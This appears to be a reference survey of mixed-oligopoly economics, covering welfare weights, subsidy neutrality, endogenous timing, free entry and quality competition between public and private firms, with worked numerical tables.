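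Delegation works only if the rival believes the manager will stick to the assigned aim. In the baseline example, the rival makes 2.14 units when it expects the public firm to make 3.57. A minister who then told the manager to make 3.93 units would raise welfare from 32.14 to 32.27. But if the rival expects the minister to interfere, it makes only 2 units, the public firm makes 4, and welfare falls back to 32.00.

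Selling shares may be a more convincing promise than a manager's contract, since outside shareholders can object if the firm sacrifices their profit. But a government that keeps 80% of the shares can usually outvote them, so selling 20% doesn't guarantee a weight of 0.80. (AI labs that promise to balance profit against a wider mission also have to make their promises believable.)

### When a subsidy makes the weight irrelevant

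White's 1996 neutrality result implies that the choice of welfare weight doesn't matter under an optimal subsidy. In the baseline example with one domestic rival, a subsidy of 3.33 per unit raises welfare to its maximum of 33.33 whatever the weight.

When a profit maximizer makes 3.33 units, the fall in price costs it 3.33 per extra unit, and the subsidy cancels this loss. It therefore stops where price equals marginal cost. A welfare maximizer ignores the subsidy and stops there too. Since both aims lead to 3.33 units, any weighted mix of them does as well.

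White assumed the same straight-line demand and rising marginal costs as the baseline example. *Optimal Privatization and Uniform Subsidy Policies* (Lin and Matsumura, 2017) proves the result for much more general demand and costs, and for any degree of partial privatization. *Mixed oligopoly, subsidization and the order of firms' moves* (Poyago-Theotoky, 2001) shows that the same subsidy works if the public firm moves first, and an article of the same name by Myles (2002) extends the proof.

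But one subsidy can't give two firms different incentives, which they need if their costs differ. Suppose the public firm's marginal cost rises twice as fast as its rival's. Ideally, the public firm would make 2 units and the rival 4. A subsidy of 4 per unit leads the private firm to make 4 units, and a public firm with a welfare weight of 1 chooses 2 by itself, so welfare is 30.

A fully privatized firm would respond to the subsidy and produce too much. Even if the government then set the subsidy at 3.10, the best level for two private firms, the privatized firm would produce 2.38 units and welfare would be 29.76. *Optimal Privatization and Subsidization Policies in a Mixed Duopoly* (Tomaru and Wang, 2018) finds the same overproduction.

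Lin and Matsumura conclude that, with the best subsidy, the government shouldn't sell any of the firm, whether its costs are higher or lower than its rival's. The usual advice differs because, without a subsidy, higher costs are a reason to sell. Lin and Matsumura hold costs fixed, but Tomaru and Wang let privatization narrow the cost gap and find that a partial sale is best unless the gap narrows a lot.

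Neutrality also fails with foreign rivals, because some of the subsidy leaves the country. Lin and Matsumura show that the government should then always sell part of the public firm. In the baseline example with a foreign rival, the best policy is a tax of 2.22 per unit on both firms, together with a welfare weight of 0.86. Domestic welfare is then 27.78, compared with 27.50 if the government keeps the whole firm and sets the best tax for that case.

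The other exception is a public leader that still moves first after privatization, which Fjell and Heywood analyzed in 2004. *Stackelberg mixed oligopoly with asymmetric subsidies* (Zikos, 2007) gives formulas for this case. In the baseline example, the best common subsidy falls to 2.69, and welfare is 33.24 instead of 33.33. Zikos shows that maximum welfare can be restored by subsidizing the leader less than the follower, in this example at 2.22 per unit for the leader and 3.33 for the follower. Lin and Matsumura think such firm-by-firm subsidies are politically unrealistic, but they also doubt that a privatized firm would keep its lead.

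Lee and Tomaru, in *Output and R&D Subsidies in a Mixed Oligopoly*, show that when firms also do research, the government can reach the best outcome with an output subsidy and a tax on research. The welfare weight affects the best research tax but not the best output subsidy.

### Costly taxes and political owners

In the baseline example, the subsidy costs the treasury 22.22 but raises welfare by only 1.19 compared with a weight of 0.80 and no subsidy. White's result assumes that raising a euro in tax costs society exactly one euro. If it costs more than about 1.08 euros, the full subsidy produces lower welfare than no subsidy, even after allowing for the higher profit that the treasury gets from the public firm. Lin and Matsumura credit Matsumura and Tomaru (2013) with showing that neutrality fails once taxation costs society more than the revenue it raises.

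Even without a subsidy, costly taxes give the public firm more reason to pursue profit, as in Capuano and De Feo's model. If a euro of tax costs society 1.30 euros, the best welfare weight in the baseline example with one rival falls from 0.80 to 0.68. A government that wanted only the firm's profit would still choose a weight of 0.33, for the reason Fershtman found. These illustrative figures, worked out for this reference, assume that the treasury gets all of the firm's profit, either as dividends or in the sale price. According to Poyago-Theotoky, Sato and Matsumura found in 2019 that a higher cost of taxation doesn't always push privatization in the same direction.

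White argued in 2002 that delegation can also help a government hide its political aims, because the government can pursue them by giving the public firm a different aim. In the baseline example, a government that valued consumer surplus a sixth more than profit would do best by telling the firm to maximize ordinary welfare, which counts the two equally. A voter who read the firm's instructions would think the government was neutral between buyers and shareholders.

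A state that owns shares for the dividends can weaken competition. *The Effect of Mixed Ownership on Competition* models a state with stakes in two competing firms, each of which gives some weight to the other's profit because they share an owner. Both then produce less than fully private firms would. In the example where units cost 2, the price rises from 4.67 to 5.08 if the state owns half of each firm. If the state instead pursued welfare and each firm gave it a weight of one half, the price would fall to 3.60.

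## Who moves first, 1998 to 2014

In the baseline example, selling part of the public firm raises welfare only slightly, and does so because both firms choose output at the same time. Cremer, Marchand and Thisse thought in 1989 that this timing was at least as plausible as one firm choosing first. Later economists asked which timing the firms would choose.

Hamilton and Slutsky designed a game in 1990 to determine who moves first. *On Public Inefficiencies in a Mixed Duopoly* (Capuano and De Feo, 2009) describes a version with two firms. Each firm first decides whether to act early or late, without knowing the other's decision. Both firms then see the two decisions. If they chose the same time, they set their outputs simultaneously. Otherwise, the early firm leads and the late one follows.

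A firm can't choose the order of moves by itself, because going early only ensures that it won't be the follower. Leading is never worse for a firm than moving simultaneously, since a leader can commit to the output it would have chosen anyway. The order therefore depends on whether each firm prefers following to moving simultaneously. If neither does, both go early and move simultaneously. If only one does, the other leads. If both do, either may lead.

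### Why a public firm changes the order

When both firms maximize profit, neither is willing to follow. In the baseline example, each earns 9.38 when they move simultaneously. A leader would expand output from 2.5 units to 2.86 to make its rival cut back, and would earn 9.52. The follower would earn only 8.50, so both firms choose to move early.

The table shows what happens when one of the two firms is public.

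| Order of moves | Public firm's output | Private firm's output | Price | Welfare | Private firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 32.00 | 6.00 |
| Public firm leads | 3.57 | 2.14 | 4.29 | 32.14 | 6.89 |
| Private firm leads | 3.75 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 32.81 | 6.25 |

Welfare and the private firm's profit are both higher when the firms move one after the other, in either order, than when they move simultaneously. Each firm therefore does best by moving at a different time from the other, even if that means moving second.

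Amir and De Feo (2014), in *Endogenous timing in a mixed duopoly*, explain this by how each firm is affected when its rival produces more. A private firm loses because the price falls. The public firm gains because, under simultaneous moves, one more unit from the private firm is worth about 4 to buyers and costs about 2 to make. A public leader therefore produces less to get its rival to produce more, and the rival benefits from the higher price. A private leader produces more to make the public firm cut back, and the public firm benefits from the private firm's extra output.

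Amir and De Feo show that this doesn't depend on linear demand. For some demand curves, a private firm produces more when the public firm does. A public leader would then expand, which hurts the private firm, so the private firm has to lead instead. In every case they cover, welfare and the private firm's profit are higher than when both firms move at once.

Buyers don't necessarily share the gain. When the public firm leads in the baseline example, the price rises and consumer surplus falls from 18 to 16.33. Buyers do better when the private firm leads.

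The numbers also show that each firm would most like the other to go first, which creates a coordination problem. If both wait, they move simultaneously and both do worse. Capuano and De Feo choose between the two sequences with a test called *risk dominance*. For each sequence, the test multiplies the two firms' losses from departing from it, and it favors the sequence with the larger product. In the baseline example, the product is 0.20 when the private firm leads and 0.13 when the public firm leads, so the test favors the private firm as leader. Capuano and De Feo get the same result in their own model wherever both sequences are possible.

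The firms could also randomize. In one equilibrium of the baseline example, the public firm goes early 22% of the time and the private firm 15% of the time, so they move simultaneously about 70% of the time. (This example and the numerical ones below are illustrations worked out for this reference.) The result that simultaneous play doesn't emerge therefore holds only when each firm settles on a definite time.

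### Leading, or caring less about welfare

With one rival, moving first has the same effect as using the best welfare weight, 0.80. A leader that also used this weight would produce too little, 3.38 units, and welfare would fall from 32.14 to 32.11.

The equivalence also holds with more rivals. The next table has three.

| Arrangement | Public firm's output | Each private rival's output | Welfare | Each private rival's profit |
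|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, fully public | 2.86 | 1.43 | 38.78 | 3.06 |
| Simultaneous, best welfare weight (0.57) | 2.19 | 1.56 | 39.06 | 3.66 |
| Fully public firm leads | 2.19 | 1.56 | 39.06 | 3.66 |
| Private firms lead | 2.50 | 1.67 | 39.58 | 2.78 |
| Public firm privatized, simultaneous | none | 1.67 | 38.89 | 4.17 |

A welfare-maximizing firm gains from moving first because it can commit to producing less. Putting less weight on welfare is another way to make that commitment, but letting the private firms move first works better than either.

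With three rivals, the firms would also choose that themselves, since the only equilibrium without randomizing has all three private firms moving early and the public firm waiting. The private firms then earn less than they would if everyone moved simultaneously, because each expands and takes sales from the other private firms as well as from the public firm. But a private firm that waited while the other two moved early would earn only 2.43, so none of them waits.

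This is the pattern that Pal found in 1998, when he first applied Hamilton and Slutsky's game to mixed oligopoly. He assumed straight-line demand and constant marginal costs. According to Balogh and Tasnádi (2011), in *Does Timing of Decisions in a Mixed Duopoly Matter?*, he found that private firms going first and the public firm second is always an equilibrium, while the public firm leads only if it has a single rival and there are just two dates to choose from. (Jacques and Lu later found further equilibria with one rival and more dates, including one where the public firm goes first.)

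De Fraja and Delbono's case for privatization looks weaker as a result. With three rivals, selling the public firm raises welfare slightly if the firms must move simultaneously, but lowers it from 39.58 to 38.89 if they choose when to move.

The order of moves can matter much more when marginal costs are constant. In the earlier example, the public firm pays 2 per unit and its private rival pays nothing. Welfare is 36 if they move simultaneously and 38 if the public firm leads. If the private firm leads, it makes 8 units, just enough to bring the price down to 2, the public firm makes none, and welfare is 48. As Capuano and De Feo point out, the public firm then serves only as a threat. Closing it, even though it sells nothing, would leave the private firm with a monopoly. The price would rise to 5 and welfare would fall to 37.5.

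### Foreign rivals and divided aims

Foreign ownership of the private firm can reverse the order. Haraguchi and Matsumura (2019), in *Endogenous Public and Private Leadership with Diverging Social and Private Marginal Costs*, report that Matsumura found in 2003 that a public firm facing a foreign rival should lead and does so in equilibrium.

In the baseline example, a public firm with one foreign rival makes 5 units however much the rival sells. When the rival sells one more unit, the price falls by 1 but imports rise by 1, and these effects on the public firm's pricing rule cancel out. The foreign firm therefore gains nothing by leading. But if the public firm leads, it cuts its output to 4.71 units. This raises domestic welfare slightly and increases the foreign firm's profit from 4.17 to 4.67.

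Matsumura's result doesn't extend neatly to markets with several private firms. In *Endogenous Timing in a Mixed Oligopoly with Foreign Competitors*, Lu finds that the public firm follows all the domestic private firms and never leads all the foreign ones. In *Privatization and timing in a mixed oligopoly*, Heywood and Ye (2009) find that with one domestic and one foreign private firm, either the public firm leads or both private firms do. Under a different version of the timing stage, only the second outcome is possible.

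Simultaneous play can return if the public firm also cares about its own profit, because a rival's extra output then both helps and hurts it. Capuano and De Feo show this for a government that counts the cost of taxes. Suppose raising a euro costs society 1.30 euros and the price is 10 minus total output, with constant unit costs. If the public firm's unit cost exceeds its rival's by less than about 0.33, both firms move early. If the gap is between 0.33 and 0.43, the private firm leads. Above 0.43, either firm may lead.

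Partial privatization can have the same effect. Bárcena-Ruiz and Garzón (2010), in *Endogenous timing in a mixed oligopoly with semipublic firms*, find an equilibrium in which firms move simultaneously when the state shares ownership with domestic investors. In the baseline example with one rival, the firms still move in sequence at a welfare weight of 0.80, but both move early at weights below about 0.59. A government that sells too much of the firm therefore also loses the benefit of sequential moves.

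### When firms choose prices

Haraguchi and Matsumura report that in 2007 Bárcena-Ruiz found the opposite of Pal's result: when firms choose prices, a public firm and a private one move simultaneously. Two private firms would move in sequence.

The public firm wants its rival to charge less, while the rival wants the public firm to charge more, so neither wants to follow. A public leader sets a lower price to pull its rival's price down, which reduces the rival's profit. If the private firm leads, it sets a higher price, which reduces welfare.

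The figures below come from applying Haraguchi and Matsumura's formulas to products halfway between unrelated and identical. The products cost nothing to make, and each would sell at 10 if it were very scarce.

| Order of moves | Public firm's price | Private firm's price | Welfare | Private firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.43 | 2.86 | 62.6 | 10.9 |
| Public firm leads | 0.77 | 2.69 | 62.8 | 9.7 |
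| Private firm leads | 1.67 | 3.33 | 61.1 | 11.1 |

Haraguchi and Matsumura extend the model to private firms that are partly foreign-owned, and to those whose production harms or benefits people outside the market. Any order of moves can then emerge. The public firm is more likely to lead if foreigners own less than half of the private firm, while a large foreign share can make the private firm the only possible leader. In models where firms choose quantities, foreign ownership has the opposite effect.

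In Balogh and Tasnádi's model, firms with limited capacity sell identical goods and set prices, and the order of moves makes no difference to welfare or profit. So a regulator using these results would need to know how firms compete before deciding whether the public firm should move first.

### When firms choose when to do research

Lee and Muminov (2020), in *Endogenous Timing of R&D Decisions and Privatization Policy with Research Spillovers*, let firms choose when to do their research, but not when to set their output. Their model has the same costs as that of Gil Moltó and colleagues. Two private firms do their research simultaneously if the spillover is below 0.25, and in sequence if it is higher. A public firm and a private firm always do their research in sequence.

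When the spillover is between about 0.17 and 0.33, the public firm has to lead. In this range, it responds to more private research by doing more of its own, which reduces the private firm's sales. A private leader would therefore do slightly less research, to limit the public firm's research. That would lower welfare, so the public firm refuses to follow.

Public leadership gives the highest welfare in this range, but the advantage is tiny. It raises welfare by less than a thousandth of a percent compared with simultaneous research at a spillover of 0.25, according to Lee and Muminov's equations.

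With complete spillovers, either firm may lead and the order matters more. In the market used earlier for this model, a private leader raises its research from 0.96 to 1.31, because the public firm's response now lowers the private firm's costs enough to make up for the lost sales. The public firm's research rises from 3.53 to 3.65, and welfare rises from 37.8 to 39.5. If the public firm leads, welfare barely changes. The private firm still prefers to follow, since it earns 13.5 as a follower and 13.1 as a leader.

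### What makes a first move believable

In the timing game, a firm that moves early can't revise its output later. This assumption is more plausible for a private leader than for a public one.

A private leader can commit to an output by producing it. In the baseline example it makes 2.5 units, more than it would have chosen had it known that the public firm would make 3.75. But by then it has already paid to make them, so it earns more by selling them all than by holding some back. A public leader has to commit to making less than it will later want to. Once its rival's output was settled, it would be tempted to make more, like a minister who can overrule the firm's manager, and having already made 3.57 units wouldn't stop it.

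If the rival expects this, the result depends on when the public firm can add output. If it adds output while the rival is still choosing, the firms in effect move simultaneously and welfare is 32.00. If it can wait until the rival's output is fixed, the rival is in effect the leader and welfare is 32.81. So a public firm that can't keep itself from adding output may do better by openly waiting than by trying to lead.

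A public firm that follows doesn't have to keep a promise it would later regret, whereas under Harris and Wiens's rule it does. But it can't make its rival go first. Amir and De Feo doubt the claim, which they trace to Beato and Mas-Colell, that a public firm's dominant position lets it impose this order.

A small plant might make a public firm's leadership believable if expanding the plant takes longer than the rival needs to respond. Tasnádi and Bakó (2017) give this idea some support in *The Kreps-Scheinkman Game in Mixed Duopolies*. They find that if firms commit to quantities before competing on price, the outcome is the same as in the Cournot model, even when one firm is public.

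A government announcement is a weaker commitment. In Japan, the Koizumi cabinet of 2001 to 2006 declared that public financial institutions should play a secondary role and let private firms lead, and it greatly reduced the size of the main ones. By 2011 the newspaper Nikkei was writing about "State Institution Capitalism", because new public institutions had taken leading roles again. "Leading" here means something looser than committing first, but a private bank that had planned its lending around the declaration would have found it unreliable within about ten years. Haraguchi and Matsumura suggest that the declining presence of foreign banks may explain the change, and that both policies could have been reasonable. Since their model can justify either policy, Japan's experience is a weak test of it.

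## Free entry of private firms, 1997 to 2018

Most of the models so far fix the number of private firms. Over several years that number can change, because firms enter when they expect a profit and leave when they keep making losses. Allowing for entry and exit reverses several of the earlier results, including the result that a public firm should pursue other goals besides welfare.

### Why too many firms can enter

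Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed that free entry can bring in too many firms if each one has to pay a fixed setup cost. A new firm counts all of its sales as a gain, but it takes some of them from existing firms. Mankiw and Whinston call this *business stealing*.

Suppose that all the firms in the baseline example are private and that each also pays a fixed cost of 1.5. With five firms in the market, each earns 1.56. A sixth would earn 0.84, so it enters. It makes 1.25 units, but the other five cut their combined output by 0.89, so total output rises by only 0.36. Buyers gain 2.61, but the five existing firms lose 3.59 in total. Including the entrant's profit, welfare falls by about 0.13.

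Firms keep entering until there are eight. Each then sells one unit at a price of 2 and just breaks even. Welfare is 32.00, compared with 33.32 with five firms, which is the best number if the government can't control how much each firm makes. (The calculations in the baseline example are again illustrations worked out for this reference.)

For a small entrant, Mankiw and Whinston's general result is approximately

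change in welfare = entrant's profit − (output that other firms give up) × (price − marginal cost)

The last term explains why the problem arises only under imperfect competition. If firms expanded until price equaled marginal cost, the output they gave up to an entrant would be worth only what it cost to make, and free entry would bring the right number of firms.

In Mankiw and Whinston's example with constant marginal costs, seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. The welfare loss from excess entry is 7.8% of the potential surplus in the first case but only 3.8% in the second, because set-up costs are lower. The loss disappears as set-up costs approach zero if competition between many firms brings the price down to marginal cost. If the firms collude instead, new firms keep entering until set-up costs have used up the entire monopoly profit.

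Free entry can also bring in too few firms. Because firms come in whole numbers, there can be one too few, as when a would-be monopolist can't cover its set-up cost even though buyers would gain more than that cost. If products differ, entry may also be too low because a new firm can't charge buyers for the full value of the variety it adds. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, confirm the original result under more general cost conditions, and find too little entry where a new firm increases its rivals' sales.

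Mankiw and Whinston's remedy is a tax on entry, such as a license fee. In the baseline example, a fee of 1 would keep out the sixth firm but not the fifth. Welfare would be 33.32. But the price would be 2.86 instead of 2, and consumer surplus would fall from 32.00 to 25.51, so buyers might reasonably prefer the excess entry.

### Why the price doesn't move

Now suppose the government takes over one of the eight private firms and runs it to maximize welfare. The table shows the outcome before and after other private firms enter or leave the market.

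| Market | Private firms | Public firm's output | Price | Consumer surplus | Private firms' total profit | Public firm's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All private | 8 | none | 2.00 | 32.00 | 0.00 | none | 32.00 |
| One public, before anyone leaves | 7 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 33.47 | −1.82 | 0.15 | 31.80 |
| One public, after one firm leaves | 6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 32.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 32.50 |

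At first the price falls, but so does welfare, as De Fraja and Delbono's result would suggest for a market with this many private firms. The private firms are now making losses, so one eventually leaves. The price then returns to 2 and welfare rises to 32.50. Buyers are as well off as they were at the start, and the whole welfare gain is the public firm's profit.

The price returns to 2 because private firms can't break even at any other price. A private firm in this market makes half as many units as the price, so if it makes q units, its profit is

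2q × q − q²/2 − 1.5 = 1.5q² − 1.5

This is zero only when q is 1 and the price is 2. The public firm's output doesn't appear in the calculation. If the public firm makes more, fewer private firms survive, but each survivor still makes 1 unit and the price stays at 2.

Where entry is free, a public firm therefore has a larger effect on which firms produce than on the price buyers pay. It holds the price down only until private firms have had time to leave.

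Matsumura and Kanda (2005), in *Mixed Oligopoly at Free Entry Markets*, found that pure welfare maximization is always the public firm's best objective once domestic private firms can enter freely. With six private rivals and no entry or exit, the best welfare weight in the baseline example would be 0.4, because a public firm that produces less leaves room for rivals that can make the next unit more cheaply. With free entry, producing less makes room for new firms instead, and each must pay its own fixed cost. Their output costs an average of 2 per unit, with 0.5 for production and 1.5 for setting up. The public firm should therefore expand until its own last unit costs 2, which is what a welfare maximizer does when the price is 2.

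A public firm that maximizes welfare even earns more here than one that maximizes profit. The welfare maximizer makes 2 units and earns 0.50, while a profit maximizer would make 1 unit and earn nothing, because new firms would enter and supply the output it had cut. As in Fershtman's model, a firm can earn more when it is known to pursue a goal other than profit.

Matsumura and Kanda also found that a market with a public firm is better than one without if and only if the public firm doesn't make a loss. If the public firm's fixed cost were 2.5 instead of 1.5, it would lose 0.50, and welfare would be 31.50, below the 32.00 achieved by private firms alone. A government can apply this test using the firm's accounts. But the test works only if entry has eliminated the private firms' excess profits, and it leaves out any saving from privatization that new entrants couldn't match.

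### When products differ

Anderson, de Palma and Thisse had already found a similar pattern in markets where firms sell different products and compete on price, in *Privatization and Efficiency in a Differentiated Industry* (working paper 1996, published 1997). Privatization is harmful in the short run because prices rise. In the long run it brings in more firms, and welfare rises if buyers care enough about variety.

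Matsumura, Matsushima and Ishibashi (2007), in *Privatization and entries of foreign enterprises in a differentiated industry*, restate the model and show why the long-run gain from privatization equals any loss that the public firm was making. Private firms charge the same break-even price with or without a public firm. The public firm charges less, so fewer private firms survive. For buyers, the benefit of one cheaper product exactly offsets the loss of variety, partly because of the mathematical form of the demand. Privatization therefore changes total welfare only by removing the public firm's profit or loss.

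The size of that loss depends on how easily buyers switch between products. The figures below come from applying Matsumura and colleagues' equations to two hypothetical markets in which six private firms could break even without a public firm.

| How buyers see the products | Private price as a multiple of unit cost | Public price as a multiple of unit cost | Public firm's profit as a share of all spending |
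|---|---|---|---|
| Quite different | 2.20 | 1.29 | −2.6% |
| Close substitutes | 1.13 | 1.12 | +0.03% |

When the products are quite different, private firms need a large markup to cover their fixed costs, and the public firm's price is too low to cover its own fixed costs. Keeping the public firm is worthwhile when the products are close substitutes, but the benefit is small. Anderson and his colleagues conclude that governments should not necessarily privatize profitable firms, even though these are presumably the easiest to sell.

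### A public firm that only has to break even

The public firm in these models adds to welfare only through its profit, so a public firm with no profit should add nothing. Bennett and La Manna (2012), in *Mixed oligopoly, public firm behavior, and free private entry*, prove this for a public firm that produces as much as it can without making a loss. They think this objective describes real public firms better than welfare maximization does, and it is easier for a government to enforce.

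In the baseline example, such a firm makes 3 units at a price of 2 and breaks even. Five private firms remain, and welfare is 32.00, the same as with eight private firms and no public one. Welfare would be 0.50 higher if the public firm stopped at 2 units, because the third unit costs 0.50 more to make than it sells for.

The result holds even if the public firm has higher costs. In Bennett and La Manna's main model, each firm has a fixed cost and a constant unit cost. Suppose the price is 10 minus total output, the fixed cost is 1, and the unit cost is 0 for private firms and 0.5 for the public firm. Without the public firm, nine private firms make 1 unit each. With it, the public firm makes 2 units and seven private firms make 1 each. The price is 1 and the industry's total cost is 9 in both cases. The public firm's two units cost an extra 1 to produce, but it replaces two private firms,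 which saves one fixed cost.

Neither nationalizing a firm nor privatizing it changes welfare in this market, but banning private firms raises it. A public monopoly that broke even would make 9.39 units at a price of 0.61, and welfare would rise from 40.5 to 44.1, because the industry would pay the fixed cost only once. Bennett and La Manna don't recommend this outright, warning that a public firm's costs might rise without competition. If its costs are too high for it to break even alongside private firms, free private entry is better than a public monopoly. When marginal costs rise with output, nationalizing or privatizing a firm still doesn't change welfare, but the case for a public monopoly no longer holds.

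Willner's model, in which welfare depends on how the gains are shared, gives the public firm a larger role. In *A Mixed Oligopoly Where Private Firms Survive Welfare Maximisation*, total output is the same as it would be under free entry, but the industry duplicates fewer fixed costs.

### Foreign entrants

A welfare-maximizing firm can't make imports cheaper by selling below marginal cost if foreign firms can enter and leave freely, because the price returns to the level at which those firms break even.

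Suppose all the private firms in the baseline example are foreign. A public firm that maximizes domestic welfare makes 5 units and leaves room for only three foreign firms. The price is still 2, so the public firm loses 4, and domestic welfare is 28.00. If the government sold the firm and it broke even like the others, domestic welfare would be 32.00. Free entry has already eliminated foreign profit, so there is none left to capture.

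The government can do better still by giving the public firm a welfare weight of 0.25. The firm then makes 2 units, and domestic welfare is 32.50. If foreigners own half of each private firm, the best weight is 0.40, and if they own none, it is 1. This matches Cato and Matsumura's 2012 finding that, with free entry, the government should sell more of the public firm when foreigners own more of its rivals. With a fixed number of firms, it should sell less. Ghosh et al. also find that selling some of the firm always raises welfare when its rivals are foreign, whether or not their number is fixed.

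The same reversal occurs in the model with differentiated products. Foreign rivals make the public firm more valuable in the short run. But if all the private firms are foreign, privatization always raises welfare in the long run, because the public firm sets its price equal to its unit cost and loses its entire fixed cost.

Matsumura and colleagues give New Zealand's state-owned bank as an example of a public firm with foreign private rivals. Their long-run result would then support selling the bank. But competition among the country's big banks is weak, which suggests that entry is not free, so the short-run result may be more relevant.

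### Selling shares after private firms have entered

All these results assume that the government sets the public firm's welfare weight before private firms decide whether to enter. Governments often set it after entry instead. Japan, for example, opened its telecommunications market in 1985 and then sold shares in NTT, the former state monopoly, from 1986 to 2016.

In *An Analysis of Entry-then-Privatization Model* (2017), the working paper version of a 2018 article, Lee, Matsumura and Sato let private firms enter first. The government then treats their number as fixed and chooses the best weight for that number. Private firms anticipate this when they decide whether to enter. The table applies the model to the baseline example, with fractional numbers of firms allowed, as in the theory. The price is 2 in every row.

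| Private firms' owners | Government sets the weight | Welfare weight | Public firm's output | Number of private firms | Public firm's profit | Domestic welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Before entry | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 32.50 |
| Domestic | After entry | 0.37 | 1.23 | 6.8 | 0.20 | 32.20 |
| Foreign | Before entry | 0.25 | 2.00 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 32.50 |
| Foreign | After entry | 0.60 | 3.39 | 4.6 | −0.47 | 31.53 |

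With domestic rivals, the government sells too much of the public firm. Once the private firms have paid their fixed costs, the government has reason to shift production to them, but more firms enter when they expect this. With foreign rivals, the government sells too little, because it is tempted to push down the price of imports. Foreign firms expect that and stay away. The public firm then makes a loss, and the country would be better off without it.

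Lee and colleagues think the mistake is easier to avoid with foreign rivals. Governments seldom buy back shares in a firm unless it is in financial trouble, so selling enough shares before foreign firms enter is a fairly credible commitment. With domestic rivals, the government has to promise not to sell more later, which is harder to believe. It could write a minimum public stake into law, as Japan did for NTT and Japan Tobacco, but it could later lower that minimum, as Japan did when it cut Japan Tobacco's to one-third.

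## Public and private providers competing on quality, 1994 to 2022

In the models so far, a public firm helps buyers mainly by selling more or charging less. But parents choosing a school and patients choosing a hospital often care more about quality than price, which the government may fix. A public provider would then have to help by improving its own quality or its rivals'.

### When buyers pay for quality

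In the standard model, buyers agree on which product is better but differ in how much more they would pay for it. A buyer who values quality at v gets vq − p from a product of quality q at price p, and everyone buys one unit. The firms first choose their qualities simultaneously, then their prices.

Grilo (1994), in *Mixed Duopoly under Vertical Differenciation*, modeled a public firm competing with an equally efficient private one when a better product costs more per unit to make. She proved that the public firm can bring about the best outcome for society, and gave conditions on costs under which every equilibrium achieves it. Laine and Ma (2017), in *Quality and competition between public and private firms*, found that her result depends on how buyers' valuations are distributed, which Grilo had assumed to be evenly.

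In one of Laine and Ma's examples, valuations are spread evenly between 10 and 11, and a unit of quality q costs q²/2 to make. The marginal cost of quality is then q. For society, each product's quality should equal the average valuation of the people who buy it, so the best qualities are 10.25 for the less demanding half of buyers and 10.75 for the rest. Two private firms would choose 9.75 and 11.25, because products that differ more compete less on price, and each would charge 0.75 above its unit cost. (This comparison and the other calculations below are illustrations worked out for this reference, unless a source is named.)

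If the lower-quality firm is public, it cares only about who buys which product, because buyers' payments are transfers. It sets its price so that the difference in prices equals the difference in unit costs. People then choose the better product only if it is worth the extra cost to them.

The private firm chooses a quality of 10.75, which happens to be the average valuation of its buyers. If it took the public firm's price as given, it would choose 10.5 to match the valuation of its marginal buyer, the one about to switch. It goes higher because better quality also leads the public firm to raise its price, which lets the private firm charge more. The public firm chooses 10.25, and each firm charges only 0.25 above its unit cost.

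Laine and Ma show that the private firm matches the average only for a few special distributions. For most others, the two qualities are either both too low or both too high.

They also find two kinds of equilibrium, one where the public firm makes the better product and one where the private firm does. The table shows what their formulas give for another of their examples, in which valuations run from 0 to 1 and higher valuations are more common.

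| Better product | Public quality | Private quality | Welfare | Private profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.2422 | 0.049 |
| Private | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.2416 | 0.148 |

The first row is the best possible outcome, but the private firm earns three times as much in the second. If lower valuations were more common than higher ones, the best outcome would have the private firm making the better product. A government that takes over one of two private firms therefore needs to know how buyers' valuations are distributed before it decides whether to make the higher- or lower-quality product, although the wrong choice reduces welfare by only about 0.3%.

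In practice, the higher-quality provider is sometimes public and sometimes private. Laine and Ma note that four of the five top-ranked American hospitals in 2016–17 were private, while American public nursing homes have higher quality than private ones. Poyago-Theotoky describes a 2008 model by Brunello and Rocco in which the public school may set a higher or lower standard than the private one. Brunello and Rocco matched the United States to the equilibrium with better private schools and Italy to the one with better public schools. This evidence is suggestive, but differences in funding could produce the same pattern.

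The public firm's success depends on charging more than its unit cost. In the first example, if it cared only about buyers and charged its unit cost, with qualities unchanged, the private firm would charge 0.125 above its own unit cost and the private firm's share of buyers would fall from a half to a quarter. Too few people would get the better product. Laine and Ma prefer to let the public firm keep its price high and to return the firms' profits to buyers through a tax and a subsidy that doesn't depend on which firm they buy from.

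The result also depends on everyone buying from one of two firms. Laine and Ma cite a 1996 finding by Delbono and colleagues that the best outcome is no longer an equilibrium if people can choose not to buy. The public firm's price then has to guide both which product people buy and whether they buy at all. Guiding the choice of product requires a price above unit cost, to match the private firm's margin, but guiding the decision to buy requires a price equal to unit cost. Adding a second private firm causes a similar problem.

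### When the private firm does too much

In 2008 Ishibashi and Kaneko got a less encouraging result from a model in which all buyers value quality equally but differ in which firm suits them. The two firms are at opposite ends of a line, with buyers spread evenly between them. Buyers dislike distance, which can represent travel or any other reason to prefer one firm. Quality is a fixed expense, like a new building, that doesn't depend on how many people use it.

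Kuo, Lai and Ueng (2019), in *Privatization neutrality with quality and subsidies*, restate the model and report that the public firm's quality is too low and the private firm's too high. The table applies their equations to a line of length 1, where a buyer's cost of distance is 4 times the distance squared and a firm's cost of quality is half the quality squared. The last column shows the welfare gain compared with zero quality.

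| First firm | First firm's quality | Private rival's quality | Welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.040 |
| Welfare weight of 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.243 |
| Fully private | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| Best for society | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The trouble comes from the public firm's pricing. Both firms have the same unit cost, so the public firm matches its rival's price to let buyers choose by quality and distance alone. When the private firm improves its product, the public firm raises its price by the full value of the improvement. The private firm gains as much from that as from the improvement itself, so its reward for quality is twice what its buyers gain. (If quality instead raised the cost of each unit sold, the private firm would stop at the right level.)

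Ishibashi and Kaneko therefore recommend selling part of the public firm. In this example, the best welfare weight is about 0.55, which removes most of the excess, and full privatization is also much better than full public ownership. The loss from a public firm is far larger here than in De Fraja and Delbono's model of output.

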